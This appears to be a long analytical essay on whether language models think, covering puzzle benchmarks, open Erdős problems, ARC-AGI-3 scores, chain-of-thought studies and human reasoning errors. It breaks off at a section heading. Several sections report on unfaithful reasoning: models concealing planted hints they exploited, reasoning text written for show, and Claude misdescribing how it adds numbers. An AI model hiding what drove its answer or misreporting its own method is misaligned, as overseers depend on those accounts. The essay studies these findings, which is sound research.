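Someone who makes one mistake in 10,000 moves knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi by any ordinary standard, but would still fail with fifteen discs, which takes at least 32,767 moves, about 24 times out of 25. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent increases that to about 693 steps.

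However, independent slips at a constant rate don't fit Apple's results. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which would mean roughly 97.5 per cent accuracy per move. A model with that accuracy would solve the five-disc puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost always. So accuracy per move must have been lower with more discs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* likewise found that step accuracy doesn't stay constant in long tasks. Random token choice doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Shojaee and colleagues removed it by setting the temperature to zero, the open model DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at eight discs instead of nine.

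Lawsen's main explanation was that the models ran out of space or stopped to save it. A 64,000-token answer has room for the twelve-disc solution but not the fifteen-disc one. He quotes a model that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". He was right about the largest puzzles, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves out those with more than twelve discs. But Lawsen concedes that the models usually failed well before this limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, which can't explain a wrong move at around move 40.

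Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns had trouble from four discs on, and often made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

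Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, and most of their programs were correct. He ran only a few trials. More importantly, this program is a standard exercise in introductory programming courses, so of all the results in the dispute it is the easiest to explain by copying. A model that fails to write out the moves can still know the method, and a correct program may not show that the model understands it.

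*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty discs. The researchers split the task so that each call to a model covered only one step. For each step they collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and they discarded any answer that showed signs of being unreliable. Without such corrections, a model that got 99.99 per cent of steps right would make about 105 mistakes. The result suggests that models can choose a single move very reliably but have difficulty sustaining a long sequence. But people designed the division into steps and the voting, so the credit belongs to the whole system rather than to a model working alone.

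Debasish Ray Chawdhuri, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, objects that a person who knew the method would almost certainly fail with twenty discs too, and that nobody would conclude from this that people can't think. That is true of twenty discs, but a patient person who knew the method could probably manage eight. The models' failure at eight discs is evidence that they were bad at following a long procedure. It is much weaker evidence that they didn't understand the procedure, and weaker still that they didn't think at all.

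### A boat that was too small

Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, contained a plain error. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues increased the number of pairs but kept a boat that held three people. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, so they were marking models wrong on unsolvable cases. They left these cases out of the revised paper, and replied that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They also suggested that larger examples may be scarce on the web, which would fit the view that models do well mainly on what they have seen.

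Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, and also for three pairs with a boat for two. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over. Each actor stays with their own agent, so no one breaks the rule, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The model had much more difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking a puzzle requires, as Lawsen had also argued. Gemini's success with 100 pairs shows that it could keep a simple routine going for a long time, which the models had failed to do in the Tower of Hanoi.

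### Open problems and checked proofs

Solutions that nobody had found before are the hardest to explain as copying. A public database lists hundreds of unsolved problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Gilestro describes a 2026 study in which Feng and colleagues gave 700 open conjectures from this database to a research system based on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Mathematicians judged its solutions to five of them to be correct and apparently new.

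Five out of 700 is a success rate of about 0.7 per cent. Reporting the five without the 695 would be misleading, since a mathematician who relied on this system would usually get no solution. But the low rate doesn't mean that the five were lucky. A proof has to be right at every step, so it is harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. The rate also doesn't measure how hard the five problems were, since a problem can stay open either because experts have failed to solve it or because hardly anyone has tried.

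One of the five solutions has also been written in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. Lean confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, which rules out a hidden gap, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what Erdős meant. Lean doesn't check whether the proof is new or show how the system found it. Confidence that the other four are correct depends on the judgment of the mathematicians who read them, and confidence that all five are new depends on how well people have searched the literature. Feng and colleagues searched the system's written reasoning for what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without citing it. The search can miss cases, because a model may not write down where an idea came from.

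Gilestro distinguishes this kind of checking from a blanket charge of contamination, which dismisses every success without saying what would answer the charge. He argues that contamination is a serious worry for old tests and much less of one for new problems with checked solutions. The problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, are new every year, and Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six set in 2025. (Gilestro gives the year as 2024.)

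A new, correct proof by a model refutes the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. Claude's rule for Knuth's problem already made that claim hard to believe. But a critic can still argue that models recombine familiar techniques until something works. Suppose a model proves a conjecture by applying a known theorem that nobody had thought to use there. The critic may say that the model copied the theorem and found the application by trial and error. Much published mathematics also fits that description, so the critic needs to say what mathematicians do that the model doesn't.

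One answer is that mathematicians have a sense of which approaches are promising. A system could instead produce a huge number of attempts with little idea of which are good, and leave a checking program or a human expert to choose among them. To tell the difference, we would need to know how many attempts the system made for each success, how well it could pick out its own correct proofs, and whether it could adapt the idea to a related problem. The last of these applies the argument from fragility to a success, since someone who really worked out a proof can usually say what would happen if we dropped one of the assumptions.

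### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, 0.50 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent.

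In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and manages the record of what has happened so far. The foundation got the lower score with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness that lets the model use OpenAI's own features for managing long records.

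If those features only help the model keep track of what it has already discovered, as a notebook helps a person, the lower score understates what the model can work out, but if they do part of the working out, the higher score overstates it. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for fair comparisons. The 37-point gap between the scores is a reason not to treat either as a measure of the model alone.

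Even the lower score is hard to explain as copying, because the environments used for these scores are not public and a player has to learn the rules while playing. But developers could have trained their models on similar games in the months after the release, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model could handle a quite different kind of task. Although the low scores in March were good evidence that the models of the time couldn't adapt in this way, they were poor evidence that language models never would.

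### When the test changes

Critics often respond to a new success by asking for a harder test, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Gilestro calls this the "AI effect", summed up in the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. His examples include chess after Deep Blue and Go after AlphaGo. He finds the same pattern in research on crows, where scientists attributed each new kind of tool use to instinct, then to conditioning, and then to a specialised adaptation.

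It can be reasonable to change a test after a machine passes it, because the pass may show that the test was a bad one. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions per second. Many people had thought that playing at this level would require something like general intelligence, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and it may not have been thinking even then. Replacing GSM8K with new versions of its questions was also reasonable, because the new versions test the same skill and models can rely less on memory to answer them.

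Gilestro proposes separating the two cases by asking sceptics what would change their minds. They should choose a test that someone could run, settle on it before the results come in, and be willing to accept a pass as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. This seems a good rule, but critics should still be free to object to a shortcut they hadn't thought of, because nobody can foresee every way of passing a test without the ability it was meant to measure. They then need to show that the system took the shortcut, and to accept that a system which passes without it has the ability.

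Gilestro applies his standard to a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings in 85 to 97 per cent of cases, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words. Gilestro calls this a double standard. He is right if Loru and colleagues would credit some knowledge to a person who got the same results by relying on what they had heard about each source.

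People who defend the models can also dismiss any failure by blaming the prompt, the tokens or the limit on output. In the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, both sides corrected mistakes and kept their conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and wrote that their core findings still held. Lawsen first assumed that models had to write out every intermediate list of moves. When commenters showed that they didn't, he gave a different explanation and wrote that his "high-level conclusion remains unchanged". Both sides may have been right to keep their conclusions, but neither had said beforehand what result would change their minds.

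Mathematicians could set up a fairer test for the next batch of Erdős problems. Before seeing any solutions, sceptics and defenders of the view that language models think could agree that experts will write several variations on each problem the system solves, and agree on how many of these it must get right. Neither side could then explain away the result by attributing success to copying or failure to the prompt.

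## Whether written-out reasoning is thinking

Current reasoning models write at length before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. In it, the models break a problem into parts, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. They usually get more answers right this way than when they answer immediately. Anyone who argues that the chain of thought only looks like thinking has to explain why writing it helps.

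According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), the researchers who made the method popular wrote that a chain of thought "emulates the thought processes of human reasoners" but left open whether the network was actually reasoning. Yet they said in their paper's title that the method elicits reasoning. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 later drew attention to an "aha moment", when the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly realised something. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) compare reading such phrases to taking a Rorschach test, in which people find meaning in inkblots.

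### Text as working memory

A network has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can carry out only a limited number of steps one after another. A longer question increases the work it can do in parallel but doesn't add layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, study a problem that exposes this limit. The problem amounts to tracking five cups in a row while a list of instructions rearranges them, each in one of 60 ways. A network could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but 128 instructions would need seven rounds, and every doubling of the list adds another. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, then once the list is long enough, any network that has to answer in one pass will do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

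Writing gets round the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, every new entry requires only one more rearrangement. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the process with a formula:

S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Here S_k is the text after k tokens, M is one pass through the network together with the choice of a token, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end. M never changes, so only the text can carry the work forward. (Later passes also use the network's activity at earlier tokens, but the network could recompute all of that from the text, and it moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that has reached the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token.)

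Levy and colleagues compare a language model's written-out reasoning to solving a problem on a whiteboard while someone wipes your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem if you wrote down whatever you would need next.

He and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers with four layers. Those that learned to write the running result solved lists of every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased that text before the final answer. Networks that learned to answer directly did well only on short lists, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. Larger reasoning models given the same problem in words also fell to chance without their chain of thought. These results fit an earlier review of the literature in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which concluded that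 written steps help mainly with mathematics and symbol manipulation, where a calculation has to proceed in order.

### What the text might be

Writing out the reasoning may be part of the model's thinking, as writing down partial products is part of multiplying two large numbers on paper. If so, the model should be unable to solve some problems without the written-out reasoning, and changing an intermediate result in it should change the answer to match.

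The thinking may instead happen inside the network, with the text as a report of it. If so, the text should include whatever influenced the answer, and the network's internal states should agree with what it has written so far. Erasing the text might make little difference to the answer, because the thinking would not depend on it.

Written-out reasoning might also only resemble thinking and help for another reason, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow. If so, text that has the right form but is unrelated to the problem should help about as much. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes a related case, in which a model reaches an answer and then writes plausible steps that did not contribute to it.

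These possibilities can be combined, since someone's working can also serve as a report, and a model may do different things on different problems.

### Easy questions and hard ones

On two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, He and colleagues let open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, then erased the text before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences instead did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing all the text.

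The sentences can probably change places because a finished chain usually states the answer, and the model only has to find it. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models tend to give the answer written in the chain even over one they have correctly computed. Erasing the text therefore shows that a model needed to write to find the answer, but not which of the written steps it used. Cutting a chain short is no better at showing this, because a model with half-finished reasoning can do worse than one with none, according to *Broken Chains* (2026).

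In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared models' written reasoning with their internal activity. At many points in each chain of reasoning, they used a probe to try to predict the model's final answer from that activity. They also stopped the model and made it answer immediately, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning so far indicated an answer.

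On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe often predicted the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90 per cent confidence as soon as the model had read the question. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

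On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average gap between their rates of improvement, where zero means equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so much of its text on hard questions may also have been for show.

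They also counted the steps on the recall questions in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation. These made up 4.5 per cent of steps in ordinary chains, but only 2.0 per cent in chains where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent. The paper's summary says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal confidence shifts a lot, but a twofold difference doesn't justify so strong a claim. Still, if "wait" and "aha" only imitated how people write, there would be little reason for them to appear more often when the model's internal confidence was lower.

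It is less clear whether the words cause the change of mind or report it. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write that it was reconsidering after its internal state had shifted, whereas with GPT-OSS the words seemed to come first. Both patterns changed with the time window the researchers chose. For the hard mathematics problems, it is difficult to treat the text as only a report, because the erasure results showed that the models couldn't produce the answers without it.

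### Hints that the text leaves out

To test whether a model's chain of thought reports everything that matters to its answer, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites the best-known results, from Chen and colleagues (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that led a model to exploit hints more often, and the model mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

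Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These figures are approximate, since different ways of classifying the same texts gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. The model was evidently able to mention hints, so inability doesn't explain the omissions.

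These results show that a chain of thought can't be assumed to be a complete report of what produced the answer. They are much weaker evidence that no thinking took place, since people also often fail to mention what influenced them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a text can be faithful to a model's reasoning without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might make a model look harder for reasons in favour of B, and those reasons might then lead it to choose B. Its text would omit the professor's influence but still describe steps that led to the answer.

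### Search records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the content of the text has to make sense at all. They trained networks from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each route, the network learned to write out a record of a standard search method called A*. The method repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

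where g(n) is the distance from the start to square n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from there to the goal. Because every line of such a record has a definite meaning, a program can check whether it is valid, which nobody can do reliably with pages of English.

The researchers then trained other networks on the same mazes and routes, but paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. The records still looked right but had nothing to do with the mazes they were paired with. The table shows how often each network found a valid route, before and after further training that rewarded correct solutions. The results for caves, which contain loops and open chambers, come from networks that had trained on a different kind of maze.

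| Text before the route in training | Loop-free mazes | After reward training | Caves | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| The maze's own search record | 79.9% | 89.6% | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Another maze's search record | 83.3% | 99.5% | 95.4% | 99.2% |

The networks trained on mismatched records never wrote a valid one, yet they did slightly better on the familiar mazes and much better on the caves. Reward training didn't restore the connection between record and route either. For the network trained on genuine records, the share of correct cave routes with a valid record fell from 85.2 to 45.7 per cent while accuracy rose.

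This is the best evidence that text can look like reasoning and improve the answer without being a line of reasoning about the problem. So a rise in accuracy is not enough to show that a model is thinking in its chain of thought. But the experiment doesn't show that networks ignore meaningful text when they have it. On familiar mazes, 97.7 per cent of the correct routes from the network with genuine records came after a valid record. When the researchers mixed genuine and mismatched records, accuracy fell at first, then recovered once nearly all the records were mismatched. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But we would also expect this dip if networks rely on the records when they are usually right, and learn to solve the maze another way when the records are never right.

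Mismatched text can't help with every problem, either. For the task with the cups, He and colleagues prove that replacing the chain with anything that doesn't depend on its content leaves a model guessing on long lists. Mazes of this size can evidently be solved some other way. The network might, for instance, work out the route while writing it, since it can read back each move it has made.

### New combinations of familiar steps

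Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that models write convincing steps only for problems close to those in their training data. They trained small networks to apply two operations to strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end. The networks got everything right when tested on the same pairs of operations used in training. When the training included every pair except one, they got that one right only 0.01 per cent of the time, and with less similar training data they scored zero.

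The written steps and the answers often didn't agree, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of pattern matching. In some tests, the networks wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then almost always gave a wrong answer. But this would happen if they performed the first operation correctly and then replaced the second with a more familiar one. In other tests, the intermediate step was wrong but the answer was right, apparently because the networks did the operations in the order they had learned, and either order gives the same result. In both cases, the written step could still have led to the answer, so the failure looks more like habit than like text with no connection to the answer. This supports the view that models associate, because the networks followed a habit instead of doing what the problem required.

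The paper also contains a theorem on how far a model's errors can rise on unfamiliar problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems. This is an upper limit, so it allows failure on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict it. It also isn't specific to chains of thought.

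With a little further training, in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples used the missing combination, the networks quickly learned to apply it. These examples were far too few for the networks to memorise the result for every string, so they must already have learned something general about the operations. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar weaknesses after training on these tasks, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strings of letters may not capture the richness of natural language. A model trained on millions of worked solutions has also seen far more combinations than these networks had.

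### Working on paper

The historian Charles Weiner described the physicist Richard Feynman's notes as a record of his day-to-day work. Feynman objected that they weren't a record, because he had done the work on the paper. Long multiplication works the same way. If someone secretly changes a digit in one of the partial products, you will get a different total, because your next step depends on what is on the page. A change to a neat copy you made afterwards would not affect the answer you had already worked out.

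A model that writes down the order of the cups is working on paper in Feynman's sense. DeepSeek-R1 was closer to making a neat copy when it wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, and the copy was inaccurate, since the model apparently already had its answer. Claude's notes on Knuth's problem may contain both kinds of writing. Claude could return to an earlier solution only because a record of it was still available, but writing "Need pure math" may have made no difference to what it tried next.

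When a person writes out a proof, each line is a key part of the input to the next. Millière and Buckner warn that this is not necessarily true of reasoning models. The network reads every token it has written, but they question whether it uses what each line means. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, working out each number from the ones before it. The program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would still reach the right answer, but an observer would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and misunderstand the working. They suggest that a model's "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly be a code for something else.

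That is possible, but a private code would not make the process any less like thinking. Many people write notes that others can't read. We just couldn't learn what the model was thinking by reading the text as English. A model also learns from human writing, where such phrases have their usual meaning. Boppana and colleagues found a link between these phrases and uncertainty, which suggests that the model keeps at least some of that meaning.

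Levy and colleagues also point out that a person uses paper to supplement memory, whereas a model has no other way to carry its work from one pass to the next. So the text matters more to the model's process than paper does to ours. But the text still doesn't think by itself, any more than Feynman's paper did, because each step takes a pass through the network and the written token holds only the result.

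In his VentureBeat article, Chawdhuri prefers to compare the text to talking to oneself, and thinks this similarity helps to show that reasoning models think. People do use silent speech to plan and to control their own thinking, according to psychological research summarised in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026). But the similarity is good evidence only if models use their text in the same way, and on the recall questions they often didn't.

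The explanation a model gives with its answer is separate from its working. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the planted hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. Mathematicians also leave their false starts out of published proofs. Users of some commercial models can't compare the two because they see only a summary of the working, as *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out.

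## What the charge assumes about human thinking

Critics who say that language models only mimic thinking imply that people do something else. They rarely describe what that is, but they usually assume some mix of four things: that people don't learn to think by imitation, that they follow reasons rather than associations, that they can tell how they reached a conclusion, and that their thinking is more than prediction. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence on these assumptions, and much of it counts against them.

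### Learning by copying

People learn to speak, count and argue largely from other people. Gilestro therefore asks why critics hold training data against a model but don't hold education against a person. Children also copy a great deal that they have no reason to copy, which counts against the reply critics might make that children copy with understanding.

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect, and then used the stick to get the reward through an opening in the front. The children copied both steps, even when the box was transparent and they could see that the first was useless. Chimpanzees tended to skip the first step with the transparent box. In 2007, Derek Lyons and colleagues praised children for spotting unnecessary actions and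 told them to leave such actions out, but the children still copied them.

Other experiments suggest that children are more selective. György Gergely and colleagues had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants later used their own foreheads, but only 21 per cent did when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. Gergely's team concluded that infants copy an odd method when the adult seems to have chosen it, though other researchers have proposed simpler explanations. Pretraining has no direct counterpart to this selectivity, because the network is scored only on how well it predicts the token the writer used, whatever the writer's purpose.

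School arithmetic is closer to the language model's situation. Suppose a child works out 52 − 17 and gets 45. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed in 1978 that many such errors come from children carefully following a slightly wrong procedure. This child took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives the right answer to 57 − 12 and every other problem that needs no borrowing. Adults who get the right answer often can't explain why borrowing works either, but we still say they worked it out. Learning a procedure by imitation evidently doesn't stop someone from thinking with it. We would be more interested in whether the child can notice that 45 must be wrong, because 45 + 17 is 62.

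### Four cards

The assumption that people follow reasons has been harder to defend since the 1960s, when the English psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to work out which cards you have to turn over to check the rule that if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other.

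The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students to try the problem got it right, while 46 per cent chose A and 4, and 33 per cent chose only A. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that very few people answered correctly even after Wason warned them, with examples, not to read the rule backwards. One of his subjects said he was unhappy with his choice but would make it again, according to Nautilus.

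The puzzle gets much easier with a different subject. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers. The cards might show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. About 75 per cent of people got this right.

In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments. Among the four selections that the early studies had reported, the correct pair made up 19 per cent of choices with abstract rules, 29 per cent with everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport, and 64 per cent with rules about what someone must or may do. If people applied the logic of "if", they would do equally well with all three kinds of rule. But in the drinking problem people take the rule for granted and look for who might be breaking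 it, while in the letter problem they judge whether the rule is true, so some of the difference may come from the question. Everyday rules, where people still judge whether the rule is true, helped much less.

The usual mistake looks like association. People tend to choose the cards the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. Association affects memory too. Grzankowski and colleagues describe experiments in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. They compare this to models that state plausible falsehoods, and add that neither error shows that the system can't also reason in other ways. Wason's students could presumably follow an argument, and some people solve the abstract puzzle without help. The experiments refute the idea that a thinker's conclusions depend only on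 logic and never on the subject of the problem.

### The same errors in models

Language models make similar mistakes. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new logic problems and gave them to people and to several models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Some of the problems were syllogisms like this one:

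All students read.
Some people who read also write essays.
Therefore some students write essays.

The argument is invalid, since the essay writers might all be non-students, but people often accept it. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when its conclusion is that some students are professors. The models showed the same bias towards believable conclusions.

On the card problem, both people and models did better with realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of the models. People's overall score was no better than chance. The 15 per cent who took longest beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Models were generally more accurate than people and made somewhat different errors. They chose the matching cards less often, but more often chose a card that the "if" part of the rule doesn't apply to, such as the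 K in Wason's version.

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer open models. All nine did better on rules about what people must do than on arbitrary rules about cards, by 5 to 45 percentage points when given no worked examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got every problem about what people must do right, and 70 per cent of the card problems. The arbitrary rules also paired things with no sensible connection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the word "must" or the familiar situation made the difference.

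Abe and colleagues also used negation to look for matching bias, the tendency to pick the cards mentioned in the rule. If the rule is that an even number must *not* be behind a vowel, the 4 becomes one of the cards to turn over, and someone who just picks the mentioned cards will be right by accident. On rules about what people must do, the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could break the "then" part 92.5 per cent of the time when the rule mentioned what was on it, and 47.5 per cent when it didn't. The strongest models always chose that card, so they showed no gap. On arbitrary rules, some of the reasoning models' mistakes went against the matching pattern.

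Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten models. They measured the effect of content on judgments about syllogisms as

½ × [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

where A(valid, false), for example, is the model's accuracy on valid arguments whose conclusions are false in the real world. The result is 0 if content makes no difference and 1 if it decides everything. Qwen3-14B, answering immediately, was right about 97.3 per cent of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 60.9 per cent of those with false ones. For invalid arguments the figures were 90.8 per cent with true conclusions and 97.1 per cent with false ones. Its score was therefore about 0.21. When the model reasoned in writing first, the score fell almost to zero.

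The researchers then found a direction for validity by comparing a model's average internal activity when it judged arguments valid with its average activity when it judged them invalid. They found a direction for truth in the same way. In the two models they examined most closely, the average similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction could make a model label an invalid argument valid, and content had larger effects in models whose two directions were more similar. So the models seem to represent validity and truth as partly the same thing.

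Language models may make the same errors as people because they learned from human writing that contained those errors, so shared errors alone don't show that models think as we do. Lampinen and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and note that people might also pick up some of their errors from one another. They also suggest that a bias toward believable conclusions is useful to both people and models, because most arguments that people meet have familiar and believable conclusions, and a model predicts ordinary text better if it expects believable statements. On this account, a model could acquire the bias even from writers who never made a logical mistake, as long as they mostly wrote about true things. They propose changing the training data to find out which explanation is right.

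Until someone does this, the errors don't strongly support either side. A critic who says a model can't be reasoning because its answers depend on the subject matter would have to say the same of Wason's students. But a good mimic of human reasoners would also get the card puzzle wrong, so an inflationist can't treat the mistake as a sign of thought.

### Explaining your own choices

In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of people chose them, so position had a large influence. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by giving a plausible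 reason for it, much as an onlooker would, without observing what actually caused it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and sometimes mentioned details that only that face had. One person said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. This effect is now called choice blindness.

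These results have limits. Someone comparing two identical pairs of stockings may truthfully say that the last pair felt softer, and its position may have influenced how it felt. People are also much better at reporting some kinds of thinking than others. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that when people talk through a problem while solving it, what they say is usually a good guide to the steps they are holding in mind. For example, someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in her head can tell you the partial products.

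### Adding 36 and 59

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's path from Dallas to Austin in 2025 also examined how it adds 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum at roughly 92 while another, running in parallel, worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

When researchers asked Claude how it had solved an addition problem, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the researchers found no such procedure in the model's activity. Pretraining would not have taught it to give a better account, because the explanations of addition in its training text describe how people add.

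The model's mistake is very like the one that Nisbett and Wilson found in shoppers, so it is not enough to show that the model is a fraud. In both cases, the explanation describes what would normally lead to such an answer. Children have made a similar mistake. In 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began answering too quickly to have done the calculation, so they had apparently noticed that they could ignore the fives. Yet for a while they still said that they had added and then subtracted.

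These children described their method wrongly, but nobody would conclude that they hadn't thought about the problem. By the same standard, Claude's false explanation doesn't show that it did no working out. It does show that we can't learn how a model adds by asking it. Claude may also be worse than people at reporting its methods. A child who carries the one can usually say so, but it is unclear whether Claude could report its two processes under any conditions.

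### Brains that predict

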